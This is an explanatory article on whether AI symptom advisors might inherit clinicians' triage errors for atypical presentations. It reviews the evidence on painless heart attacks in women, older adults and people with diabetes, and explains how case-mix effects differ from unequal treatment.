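# Do AI medical advisors miss the same patients that doctors and nurses miss?

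## Triage, unusual symptoms and three ways an AI could repeat human errors

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care before anyone knows the diagnosis. Suppose a 78-year-old woman with diabetes walks into an emergency department. She has felt tired since the morning, gets out of breath crossing a room, and feels sick, but she has no chest pain. She is having a heart attack, but nobody will know that until the test results arrive, and a nurse has to decide before then whether she can sit in the waiting room. Nurses and doctors sometimes rate patients like her as less urgent than they are. Many people now describe symptoms to an AI advisor, a system built on a large language model that tells patients or clinicians what symptoms may mean and how urgent they are. Such a system may have learned to underestimate the urgency of the same cases.

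Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale that runs from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of departments, while Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, give a figure of more than 70%. The nurse works through four questions in order:

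- Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, she is a level 1.
- Is the situation high-risk, is she newly confused, or is she in severe pain or distress? Any of these can make her a level 2.
- If not, how many kinds of resource will the visit take? All laboratory tests together count as one kind and intravenous fluids as another. Two or more kinds mean level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
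- Do the vital signs call for a second look? In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider a higher level.

The 78-year-old woman's triage level depends mostly on whether the nurse sees a high-risk situation. She has no chest pain, and chest pain that suggests acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in blood flow to the heart muscle, is one of the handbook's standard examples of level 2. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that cardiac events can show as fatigue, nausea, vomiting or weakness, and tells nurses to pay close attention to female patients. A nurse who thinks of the heart will assign level 2, but one who thinks of a stomach infection will go on to count resources, expect blood tests and fluids, and assign level 3. Her vital signs may not correct the error, because age and long-term medicines can blunt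 the body's responses. A beta-blocker, for instance, holds the heart rate down. Level 3 also has no time limit, because the ESI, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, does not tie each level to a maximum wait.

Undertriage is rating a patient as less urgent than their illness warrants, and overtriage is the opposite error. Undertriage can delay care. Sax and colleagues studied 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions in 21 Californian emergency departments. Among those with a tear in the wall of the aorta, undertriaged patients spent about 64 minutes longer in the department before transfer or admission than correctly triaged ones. The researchers found no meaningful delay in ordering the key heart tests for patients with major heart attacks, probably because all 21 departments had a routine for rapid electrocardiograms. Overtriage can harm other patients by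 giving a bed they need to someone who could have waited.

For a patient like this one, the most important number is the miss rate, which is the share of truly urgent cases that a nurse or a model rates as not urgent. If 50 of 1,000 visitors have something urgent and the nurse tells 5 of those 50 to wait, the miss rate is 10%. Those five errors would lower accuracy across all 1,000 visitors by only half a percentage point.

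Labeling every patient urgent would reduce the miss rate to zero, so a miss rate means little without the overtriage rate. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026), a systematic review of 27 studies, roughly estimates both effects. In its scenarios, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 emergency visits but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more. These figures, like the review's findings on equity, are projections based on assumptions. The review recommends checks within patient subgroups before hospitals adopt such tools routinely.

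An AI advisor's misses are also harder to count than a nurse's, because a nurse records a triage level, while a chatbot writes a paragraph that is worded differently each time. Someone then has to decide whether "get this looked at soon" means tonight or next week. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) avoided this problem by testing 16 models that assign a probability to each of a fixed set of triage categories. The best model triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly.

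### What makes a presentation atypical

The woman has a common illness that shows itself in an unusual way. An atypical presentation is an illness that appears without the features most often seen or taught for it. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) traces the fullest version of this definition to a 2008 review of primary care by Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues. In that version, the missing features may be the ones patients most often have, the ones that come with advanced disease, or the ones in the textbook. A case can therefore be typical by one measure and atypical by another, as when most women over 75 with some disease report a symptom that the textbook leaves out.

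Researchers have not agreed on how to define an atypical presentation. Harada and colleagues reviewed 56 papers that connect atypical presentations with diagnostic error, and only 34 explained how they had identified atypical cases. Definitions differed even for a single disease. Some studies of heart attack and acute coronary syndrome counted every patient without chest pain as atypical, while another counted patients whose main complaint was throat discomfort. What counts as atypical also changes over time. The review's protocol, *Definitions and Measurements for Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors*, gives the example of loss of taste, which doctors first considered an unusual symptom of COVID-19 but soon came to see as typical.

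In the study by Sax and colleagues, chest pain was the first or second listed complaint for 78.7% of the patients with major heart attacks. For about one in five, it was not. These figures come from triage records, which may not match what the patients felt. The share varies with age, sex and diabetes.

Harada and colleagues also propose sorting clinical features into four types, which helps explain why some atypical cases are easier to miss than others. Primary features are the ones textbooks always list, such as chest pain in a heart attack. Suggestive features are less classic but still point towards the disease, as sudden fluid on the lungs points towards a heart problem. Uncommon features belong to the disease but seldom appear. Chameleon features are classic signs of a different condition. The woman of 78 lacks the primary feature, her breathlessness is at best suggestive, and her nausea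 is close to a chameleon feature because it fits a stomach infection so well. The review includes a small experiment on stroke, with 27 participants, in which 35% of physicians misdiagnosed a mild, atypical case and none misdiagnosed a typical one.

### Who asks an AI about symptoms

Patients at home are the largest group. For *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. A quarter said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is effectively triage. Overall, 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of the health purposes in the survey. The figure is 44% among those under 30 but 17% among those 65 and over, so the patients most likely to worry an emergency nurse are the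 least likely to use chatbots, though about one in six still do. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people of all ages worldwide consult ChatGPT about health each day.

Clinicians also use AI, but mostly for tasks other than diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported using AI for at least one task in their practice. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who are aware of such tools at work but don't use them.) The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, which 39% reported, while only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

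Triage desks have started using AI as well. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December that the institute will extend an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites, after a pilot in which the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. In emergency departments, AI more often advises nurses than replaces them. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises one evaluation in which nurses with an AI support tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. This average improvement doesn't show whether the tool helped with patients whose symptoms were misleading.

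A language model learns about such patients during training. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which can include textbooks, journal articles and patients' own stories. They then train it further on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies and tasks with checkable solutions, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing a text. The first stage rewards the model for matching what people wrote. If a doctor wrote "gastritis" and the patient turned out to have had a heart attack, next-word prediction does not correct the mistake.

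### What it could mean to inherit an error

Saying that a model trained on human writing will "inherit" human errors can mean at least three different claims about what the model does, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

A model may be weak on unusual symptoms whatever the patient's sex or age, with its accuracy falling as the symptoms become less typical. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The researchers gave it 25 written cases of common diseases, which two physicians had graded from nearly typical to markedly atypical. The model's first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 67% of the most typical cases and 17% of the least typical. It listed the set's one heart attack,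 in a woman of 55, as its second suggestion, but did not list a torn aorta in a man of 60. With so few cases, the percentages are imprecise, and they are weak evidence about current models.

A more serious criticism is that a model gives different advice for the same symptoms depending on the patient's group. For example, a woman and a man, both 78, might describe the same tiredness, breathlessness and nausea, and the model might recommend the emergency department for him and rest for her. Researchers test for this by changing only the patient's sex, or some other attribute, and running the case again. A difference in the answers is not always an error, because age and sex help predict risk. The Emergency Nurses Association notes that the choice between level 2 and level 3 for abdominal pain may depend on the patient's age, and a model that gave a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old identical advice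 about every symptom would be a bad one. The criticism is justified when the difference in advice has no medical reason, especially when the model lowers the urgency for a group whose risk is just as high.

There is also a way for a model to treat like cases exactly alike and still fail one group more often, which is the case-mix effect: the gap arises because one group has more of the hard cases. Some invented numbers make it plain. Say a model misses 5% of urgent cases with typical symptoms and 30% of urgent cases with atypical symptoms, and that these rates are the same for everyone. In a group where 30% of urgent cases are atypical, the miss rate is

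0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 30% = 12.5%.

In a group where 45% are atypical, it is

0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 30% = 16.25%.

Out of 10,000 urgent patients in each group, the model misses 1,250 in one and 1,625 in the other. It wrongly classifies 375 more people in the second group as able to wait, even though it would give any two patients with the same symptoms the same answer. This gap of 3.75 percentage points is the difference between the groups' shares of atypical cases (15 points) multiplied by the difference between the model's miss rates for atypical and typical cases (25 points). If either difference were zero, there would be no gap, so a case-mix effect depends on the model being worse at unusual symptoms.

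Unequal treatment can produce the same overall miss rate, so a group's rate alone doesn't reveal the cause. Suppose a third group has the same 30% share of atypical cases as the comparison group, but the model gives less weight to its atypical cases and misses 42.5% of them.

| Group | Atypical share of urgent cases | Typical cases missed | Atypical cases missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
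| Comparison group | 30% | 5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| More atypical cases, same treatment | 45% | 5% | 30% | 16.25% |
| Same mix of cases, worse treatment | 30% | 5% | 42.5% | 16.25% |

The remedies are different. Getting the model to disregard who the patient is could bring the worse-treated group's miss rate back to 12.5%, but it would not help the group with more atypical cases. That group would benefit from a model that is better at recognizing unusual symptoms in general. If developers halved the miss rate for atypical cases from 30% to 15%, the overall miss rate would fall to 8% in the comparison group and 9.5% in the group with more atypical cases, and the gap would shrink from 3.75 percentage points to 1.5.

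A case-mix gap is still harmful. A woman whose illness the model misses is no better off if it would also have missed a man with her symptoms. The gap is also harder to identify in real data than in a table, because someone has to label each case as typical or atypical, and the published definitions disagree. Even with an agreed definition, two labels are crude. If one group's atypical cases tend to involve only nausea, while the other group's include some chest tightness, the model will miss more of the first group's cases even after the researcher has separated typical from atypical. That difference in symptoms will then look like a difference in how the model treats the two groups.

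## How heart attacks and other emergencies present in women, older people and people with diabetes

The size of a case-mix effect depends on how many of a group's urgent cases lack the expected symptoms. Estimates from very large hospital registries put the share of heart attack patients without chest pain anywhere from fewer than one in ten to more than one in three. Researchers still disagree about how much this share differs between women and men.

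A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, is the death of heart muscle, usually because a clot has blocked an artery that supplies it. Doctors classify heart attacks by whether one part of the electrocardiogram, the ST segment, is raised. If it is, the heart attack is called a STEMI, and the patient needs the artery reopened as fast as possible. If it isn't, the heart attack is called an NSTEMI, and the diagnosis depends heavily on troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

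Heart attack pain often spreads beyond the chest. According to one theory, nerves from the heart share pathways to the brain with nerves from the arms, neck, jaw and upper abdomen, so the brain cannot tell where the signal began. Khan, Karim and colleagues (2023) discuss this theory in *Atypical Presentations of Myocardial Infarction*, a review of 52 case reports. The patients in those reports had complaints as varied as earache, stomach pain and days of hiccups. Doctors tend to publish the strangest cases, so the review does not show how common these complaints are.

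### Heart attacks without chest pain

*Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues, 2000) is one of the largest counts of heart attacks without chest pain. It covers 434,877 confirmed heart attacks at 1,674 hospitals between 1994 and 1998, drawn from the National Registry of Myocardial Infarction, an industry-funded US database. About a third of the patients (142,445) had no chest pain when they reached the hospital. Their average age was 74.2, against 66.9 for the rest. Women made up 49.0% of the group without chest pain and 38.0% of the group with it. Diabetes was also more common in the group without chest pain (32.6% against 25.4%), as was earlier heart failure (26.4% against 12.3%).

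Those percentages describe the people who had no pain. Anyone judging urgency needs the reverse, which is the chance that a heart attack in, say, a person with diabetes will come without pain. The registry's totals allow a rough calculation. About 46,400 of the painless patients had diabetes, as did about 74,300 of the 292,432 patients with pain, so around 38% of heart attacks in people with diabetes were painless. The same method gives the other figures:

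| Characteristic | Painless share of heart attacks with it | Painless share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Female sex | 39% | 29% |
| Diabetes | 38% | 31% |
| Earlier heart failure | 51% | 29% |

Previous heart failure is associated with a much larger difference than sex or diabetes. Someone with heart failure may be breathless on most days and mistake a heart attack for their usual breathlessness. The calculation doesn't adjust for age, which could explain part of each difference.

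Patients without pain took an average of 7.9 hours to reach the hospital, against 5.3 hours for patients with pain. Doctors had confirmed the diagnosis at admission for 22.2% of them, against 50.3% of patients with pain. Only 25.3% received clot-dissolving drugs or emergency angioplasty (opening the artery with a balloon), against 74.0%, and they were less likely to get aspirin, beta-blockers or heparin. In the hospital, 23.3% of them died, against 9.3%. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Canto and colleagues estimated that patients without pain had 2.21 times the odds of death. A registry cannot show how many of those deaths faster treatment would have prevented, because the patients without pain were older and sicker to begin with, and the researchers could adjust only for what hospitals had recorded.

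The share of painless cases was much lower in the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events (GRACE). *Acute coronary syndromes without chest pain, an underdiagnosed and undertreated high-risk group* (Brieger, Eagle and colleagues, 2004) reports on 20,881 patients in 14 countries who came to a hospital with a suspected acute coronary syndrome. Of these, 1,763 (8.4%) did not have chest pain among their main symptoms.

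Much of the gap between 8.4% and 33% probably comes from which patients each registry included. GRACE took patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome, which doctors are less likely to suspect in a patient without pain. It also included unstable angina, in which the heart muscle is short of blood but has not died. Troponin stays normal in unstable angina, so doctors rely on the patient's description of chest pain to diagnose it, and painless cases are hard to identify. Khan and colleagues cite atypical symptoms in 5.7% of patients with unstable angina and 12.3% of those with NSTEMI.

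The two registries had similar findings on what happened to patients without chest pain. In GRACE, doctors did not at first recognize the acute coronary syndrome in 23.8% of these patients. The figure for patients with chest pain was about 2%, according to *Beware of painless heart attacks*, a report in the workplace safety magazine ISHN. In-hospital deaths were 13% without chest pain and 4.3% with it. Brieger and colleagues also grouped the patients by main symptom. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.0 times as high for those who fainted or nearly fainted, 1.6 times for those with nausea or vomiting, and 1.4 times for those with breathlessness. The 78-year-old woman at the triage desk, who is sick and breathless but has no pain, therefore belongs to a group with a higher risk of dying than patients with chest pain.

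### How the difference between women and men changes with age

Women have heart attacks later in life than men, so comparing all women with all men mixes the effect of sex with the effect of age. Canto, Rogers and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the two in *Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation*, using data from a US registry from 1994 to 2006. Among 1,143,513 patients, the women's average age was 73.9 and the men's was 66.5. Chest pain was absent in 42.0% of the women and 30.7% of the men.

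The researchers reported the difference within each age group as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of patients without chest pain divided by the number with it, and a ratio of 1 would mean that women and men had the same odds. The raw percentages amount to an odds ratio of about 1.6. Within age groups, and after adjustment for other characteristics, the ratios were much smaller:

| Age | Odds of having no chest pain, women compared with men | Odds of dying in the hospital if painless, women compared with men |
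|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| 45–54 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 55–64 | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| 65–74 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 75 and over | 1.03 | 0.81 |

The percentages for men in these two examples are invented to illustrate the ratios. If 15% of men under 45 had no chest pain, a ratio of 1.30 would mean that about 19% of women that age had none. If 45% of men over 75 had none, a ratio of 1.03 would mean that about 46% of women that age had none. So a woman of 78 having a heart attack is hardly more likely to have no chest pain than a man of 78, although both are much more likely to have none than a person of 40. Most of the raw gap between women and men reflects the women's greater age and other differences between the groups.

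Young people can have painless heart attacks too. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching series for emergency doctors, highlights the registry's finding that almost a fifth of women under 45 who had a heart attack reported no chest pain. These women had somewhat higher odds of dying than men of the same age who also had no chest pain, but in the oldest group, the women's odds were lower than the men's.

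The analysis left out nearly half of the registry's 2,160,671 patients. It excluded those who had come from another hospital, those for whom the heart attack was a secondary diagnosis, and those whose age, sex or symptoms were missing, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Association of Age and Sex With Myocardial Infarction Symptom Presentation* (2012). If staff were more likely to leave the symptoms blank for confused or very ill patients, the remaining data would understate how often the oldest patients had no pain. A systematic review of 69 studies, summarized in NEJM Clinician, also found that more women than men lack chest pain and that the difference declines with age. The review did not pool the numbers because the studies reported symptoms so differently.

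Age also makes the later steps of diagnosis harder. In *Non-ST elevation acute coronary syndrome in women and the elderly*, Varghese and Wenger (2018) report that older patients more often arrive with signs of serious heart failure, such as fluid on the lungs, and that many have abnormal electrocardiograms even when they are well. A new abnormality is then hard to spot. According to the same paper, women and older patients still usually have the typical symptoms.

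### Most women with heart attacks do have chest pain

*Sex Differences in Symptom Presentation in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (van Oosterhout, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) combined 27 studies of patients with a confirmed diagnosis and found that chest pain was the most common symptom in both sexes, reported by 74% of women and 79% of men. A woman who had learned only that women's heart attacks are different might wait at home with crushing chest pain, and these findings give her good reason not to.

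In the same analysis, women had 2.15 times men's odds of pain between the shoulder blades, 1.64 times the odds of nausea or vomiting and 1.34 times the odds of breathlessness, but 0.70 times the odds of chest pain and 0.84 times the odds of sweating. Adding newer studies to older ones barely changed these results, which suggests that the differences are real. The ratios compare women with men and do not give the share of women who have each symptom, so 2.15 does not mean that pain between the shoulder blades is the usual sign of a heart attack in a woman. The European Society of Cardiology's *Women's heart attack symptoms are not all that different* (2020) lists the same top three symptoms for both sexes: chest pain, sweating and shortness of breath.

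Interviews with younger patients showed even smaller differences. In the VIRGO study, which Varghese and Wenger also discuss, researchers interviewed 2,009 women and 976 men aged 18 to 55 who were in 103 US hospitals after heart attacks. Chest pain, defined to include pressure, tightness and discomfort, occurred in 87.0% of the women and 89.5% of the men. The women were more likely to have at least three other symptoms as well, such as palpitations or jaw pain (61.9% against 54.8%), and to attribute their symptoms to stress or anxiety (20.9% against 11.8%). A woman who believes she is anxious may describe her symptoms as anxiety to a nurse or an AI advisor, even when her chest hurts.

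*Presenting Symptoms in Men and Women Diagnosed With Myocardial Infarction* (Ferry, Anand and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,941 people at one emergency department in Edinburgh whose doctors had ordered a troponin test for a suspected acute coronary syndrome. Before anyone knew the diagnosis, a research nurse who did not know the test result wrote down the symptoms each patient reported. Two physicians later decided independently who had had a heart attack, and a third settled disagreements. They identified 90 women and 184 men with the main type of heart attack, as distinct from heart damage that follows another problem such as anemia or a very fast heartbeat.

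Chest pain was a presenting symptom for 93% of these women and 93% of these men. More of the women (77%) than the men (59%) had typical pain, which Ferry and colleagues defined as pain in the chest, arm or jaw that the patient described as something like heavy, tight or crushing. Across the whole study, women reported more symptoms alongside the pain than men did, including nausea (34% against 22%) and pain spreading to the back (31% against 17%). The researchers suggest that these extra symptoms can confuse clinicians and may have led to the idea that women's heart attacks are atypical.

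However, textbook symptoms did little to separate heart attacks from other causes in these patients. A likelihood ratio measures how much a finding changes the odds of a disease. Ferry and colleagues calculated a ratio of 1.18 for women with at least three typical features. About 12% of the women in the study had a heart attack, and having these features raised that probability to only about 14%. For men the ratio was 1.09, which the study could not distinguish from no effect. So whether a patient describes typical symptoms is a poor basis for ruling a heart attack in or out.

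*Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* reports similar results for 1,802 patients (57.6% female) who sought urgent primary care for chest pain. Most features of the pain did not differ by sex, but women more often had pain behind the breastbone and pain that spread, while men more often had mild pain on the left side. Because everyone in the cohort had chest pain, the study cannot show how many women had a heart attack without it.

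### Why the studies disagree

These figures come from patients of different ages, and the researchers learned about their symptoms in different ways. *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management*, a study from Pakistan, used software to search the discharge summaries of 5,358 heart attack patients and found symptoms described for 3,339 of them.

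| Study | Patients | Source of the symptoms | Women with chest pain | Men with chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canto and colleagues, 2012 | US registry, all ages | Hospital data | 58% | 69% |
| Pakistani discharge summaries | One hospital, average age in the sixties | Doctors' written summaries | 56% | 69% |
| VIRGO | US hospitals, ages 18 to 55 | Interviews after diagnosis | 87% | 90% |
| Ferry and colleagues | One Scottish hospital, no STEMI | Interviews before diagnosis | 93% | 93% |

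Age explains some of the disagreement. VIRGO's oldest patients were 55, while the average woman in the US registry was almost 74. But even among young women, chest pain was less common in the registry. Almost a fifth of its women under 45 had no chest pain, compared with 13% of the women in VIRGO.

The way people record symptoms probably matters too. Patients often say "pressure" or "discomfort" and deny pain. Ferry and colleagues argue that a doctor may then record no chest pain, and that anyone who later works from the notes will count the case as painless. When researchers ask patients directly and define chest pain broadly, they find it in more patients. *Analysis of Clinical and Epidemiological Profiles as Predictors of Complications in Women* reports that 96.3% of 80 women in a cardiac care unit had chest pain under the broad definition.

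A narrow definition of chest pain can't have lowered the US registry's figures, because its definition was already broad. I.M. Matters' *Different MI presentations between the sexes diminish with age, observational study finds* (2012) describes it as covering chest discomfort, pressure or tightness, and pain in the arm, neck or jaw. If recording is to blame, the information was lost earlier, when a busy clinician wrote down what the patient said. The registry also recorded no symptoms other than chest pain, as Healio's *Younger women more likely than men to experience MI without chest pain* (2012) notes, so nobody can check what the patients recorded as having no chest pain complained of.

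The interview studies have the opposite problem, because they can miss painless patients. Ferry and colleagues could include only people whose doctor had ordered a troponin test, and they acknowledge that doctors may not have tested patients with less typical symptoms. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 women with a heart attack have chest pain, and that doctors test all 80 but only 6 of the 20 without pain. The study would then find chest pain in 80 of 86 women, or 93%. If 88 of every 100 men had chest pain and doctors again tested all of those with pain and 30% of those without, the study would find it in 96% of men, so a true difference of 8 percentage points would appear as 3.

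The Edinburgh researchers doubt that the bias was large, because doctors order troponin tests very freely. But their study also left out patients who could not give consent, which would include many who were confused. It had only 90 women with heart attacks, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

A single troponin limit for defining a heart attack also misses more women than men, because healthy women have less troponin in their blood. When the Edinburgh team replaced a single limit of 50 nanograms per liter with limits of 16 for women and 34 for men, they found that the old limit would have missed 27 of the 90 women with heart attacks and 9 of the 184 men. In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, the same change raised the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack from 11% to 22% and the share of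 men from 19% to 21%.

Older studies therefore left out many women whose heart attacks released little troponin. In Edinburgh, 20 of the 27 reclassified women had typical pain, about the same share as among the other women. This small sample gives no sign that leaving such women out made older studies understate the difference in symptoms between the sexes. The troponin limit changes how many women are diagnosed, but in this sample it does not explain why studies disagree about chest pain.

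Most women with a heart attack have chest pain, though they are probably slightly less likely to have it than men of the same age. The pooled difference of 5 percentage points is more believable than the 11 points in the US registry or the zero in Edinburgh, but part of it will be due to age.

### The dispute over the word "atypical"

Many cardiologists now want to stop describing chest pain as atypical. The 2021 US guideline on chest pain replaces "typical" and "atypical" with "cardiac", "possibly cardiac" and "noncardiac". *Top Things to Know*, the American Heart Association's summary of the guideline, includes the heading "Atypical Is Out." The American College of Cardiology's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021) explains that "chest pain" should cover pressure, tightness, squeezing, heaviness and burning, including when they are felt in the shoulder, arm, neck, upper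 abdomen or jaw. A newer US guideline on acute coronary syndromes, published in February 2025, updates the older guidelines on STEMI and NSTEMI and is mainly about treatment.

The main objection to the word "atypical" is that it misleads people about how dangerous the pain is. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Chest Pain Evaluation* says the guideline dropped the word because patients can take it to mean that their pain is harmless. Doctors can make the same mistake. Martha Gulati, the guideline's first author, said in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that the word "has taken on a meaning to imply it is not cardiac". A nurse who reads "atypical chest pain" in a record may give the patient less priority, even if the doctor who wrote it meant only that the pain was unusual.

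Another objection to the word "atypical" is that it treats men as the standard. Annemarijn de Boer, one of the researchers on the 2020 meta-analysis, complained that people often call heart attack symptoms typical in men and atypical in women, despite the many similarities. Her team concluded that researchers have known about the differences for so long that neither label makes sense any more. Ferry and colleagues reach a similar view because, in Edinburgh, men more often than women had pain that didn't match the textbook description. They worry that clinicians who expect unusual symptoms in women will give too little weight to the usual ones.

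The lack of an agreed definition also makes figures for "atypical" cases hard to compare. *Gender Particularities and Prevalence of Atypical Clinical Presentation* (Negrea, Zdrenghea and colleagues, 2022) found atypical symptoms in 5 of 109 Romanian patients (4.6%), and cites a study of unstable angina in Alabama that put the figure at 51.7%. The Romanian study counted patients as typical if their discharge papers said so, even without a description of the pain.

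Researchers have some reason to keep the word "atypical". The guideline's three terms describe kinds of chest pain, so they don't cover patients who have none. They also sort patients by suspected cause, but a study of whether nurses or AI advisors do worse on unusual cases has to sort patients by symptoms. Researchers can meet the objections to the word by stating exactly which feature is missing, as in "heart attack without chest pain", and by keeping "atypical" out of anything a patient or triage nurse will read. "Possibly cardiac" is better at a triage desk because it names the problem the nurse should worry about.

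### Diabetes, nerve damage and silent heart attacks

Diabetes could make a heart attack hurt less. Years of high blood sugar can damage the autonomic nerves, which help control the heart, gut and blood vessels. Pain fibers from the heart travel alongside some of these nerves. If the damage reaches those fibers, a blocked artery may cause little or no pain, and the person may notice only breathlessness, nausea or sudden tiredness. The same damage can keep the heart rate from rising normally, which removes another warning sign. Khan and colleagues mention autonomic nerve damage as a possible reason for atypical symptoms in people with diabetes but do not test it.

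In both large registries, diabetes was more common among patients without pain. In the US registry, roughly 38% of heart attacks in people with diabetes were painless, compared with 31% in everyone else. The gap is modest, and most people with diabetes did have chest pain. The comparison also can't show that nerve damage is the cause. People with diabetes are more likely to have heart failure, which was associated with a much larger difference in the rate of painless heart attacks in the same data, and the percentages aren't adjusted for age. A proper test would compare people with diabetes of the same age, some with nerve damage and some without.

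Case reports cannot fill the gap. Diabetes was the most common other illness in the reports that Khan and colleagues collected, affecting 17 of 56 patients (30%). But about a quarter of the US registry's patients with ordinary chest pain also had diabetes, so 30% in a small, hand-picked set of cases proves very little.

Hospital registries also miss every heart attack that never brings the patient to a hospital. Such an attack can leave a lasting mark on the electrocardiogram, which doctors may discover years later. Negrea and colleagues cite the Framingham study, in which residents of a Massachusetts town had a routine electrocardiogram every two years. Over about 30 years, more than a quarter of heart attacks were found only through these tests. Half of those, or roughly one in eight of all heart attacks, caused no symptoms that the person could recall, and the other half caused symptoms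 that did not lead to a diagnosis.

Some people with undiagnosed heart attacks had no symptoms, so they had no reason to consult a triage nurse or AI advisor. Triage could help the others, who felt something that they or their doctors put down to another cause. *Sex-Based Differences in the Presentation of Myocardial Infarction*, a case report, cites a study of 563 people in which about 30% of women's heart attacks and 16% of men's had gone undiagnosed. The people with unrecognized attacks also tended to have higher blood sugar. This evidence is thin and second-hand, but it is consistent with hospital figures underestimating painless attacks in women and people with diabetes.

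### Other emergencies

Several other emergencies can also lack their usual signs in older people. A serious infection, for example, may not cause an obvious fever, because the fever response often weakens with age and many older people have a lower normal temperature. Someone who is normally at 36.0°C can warm by 1.5 degrees during a serious infection and still reach only 37.5°C, below the common cutoff of 38°C.

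Abdominal emergencies can also cause few obvious symptoms in older people. A burst appendix or a hole in the bowel usually makes the abdominal muscles tighten and hurt when touched. An older patient's abdomen may stay soft, partly because the muscles are thinner, and steroids or strong painkillers can hide the signs that remain. The patient may complain only of feeling unwell or not wanting to eat.

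Confusion or a fall may be the first sign of almost any serious illness in a frail person. Frailty means several body systems have lost their reserves, so a small strain has a disproportionately large effect. In the *Updated Geriatric Cardiology Guidelines of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology*, Feitosa-Filho, Peixoto and colleagues (2019) describe how an infection or a new medicine can make a clear-headed person delirious, or leave someone who walked steadily unable to get around. They cite a review that found frailty in 10.7% of older people living at home, although individual studies ranged from 4.0% to 59.1%. A family member who types "Mum is muddled and keeps falling" into a chatbot may be describing pneumonia, a heart attack or a reaction to a new medicine.

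Older people can also have heart attacks without chest pain, but small studies are a poor guide to how often this happens. *Retrospective Analysis of Atypical Chest Pain Presentations in Older Adults* (Somo, Okobi and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,470 emergency visits by Americans aged 65 and over. Only 15 ended with a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, and 7 of those patients (47%) had complaints such as weakness or dizziness without chest pain. If two more or two fewer of the 15 had come in without chest pain, that percentage would have changed by 13 points.

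Most women with a stroke have at least one of the familiar signs: a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech. Some have confusion, headache, dizziness or general weakness, with or without a familiar sign. These symptoms are easy to mistake for migraine, an infection or anxiety. As with chest pain in a heart attack, a woman can have the classic sign along with several vaguer symptoms, and a listener may focus on the vaguer ones.

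Diabetic ketoacidosis is an emergency that can be missed when blood sugar is not very high. The body has too little insulin to use sugar properly, so it burns fat, and acids called ketones build up in the blood. The patient feels sick, vomits, has stomach pain and breathes fast. Blood sugar is usually very high, and patients and clinicians learn to look for that, but it sometimes stays below the traditional cutoff of 250 milligrams per deciliter and can be close to normal. Diabetes drugs known as SGLT2 inhibitors can cause these lower readings because they make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine while ketones continue to rise. Fasting and pregnancy can also cause them. If a patient with these symptoms reports a sugar reading of 180, a nurse or an AI advisor may conclude that her diabetes is under control and suspect a stomach infection. A ketone test would reveal the problem.

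### Which group has the strongest evidence

The evidence is strongest for older people. The large registries all show that painless heart attacks become more common with age in both sexes, and age has a similar effect in infections and abdominal emergencies. The reasons are well understood. Older bodies react less strongly, and older patients more often have other illnesses that hide a new one.

The evidence for a difference in symptoms is second strongest for women. Far more research compares women with men than compares people with and without diabetes, but the difference in chest pain shrinks when researchers account better for age and ask patients directly. There is stronger evidence that women more often have additional symptoms, such as nausea and back pain, than that they more often have no chest pain.

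The evidence is weakest for diabetes, although the explanation is convincing. The registries show a modest difference, which heart failure and age could partly explain. Near-normal blood sugar in ketoacidosis is a separate problem because the misleading sign comes from the diabetes itself or its treatment.

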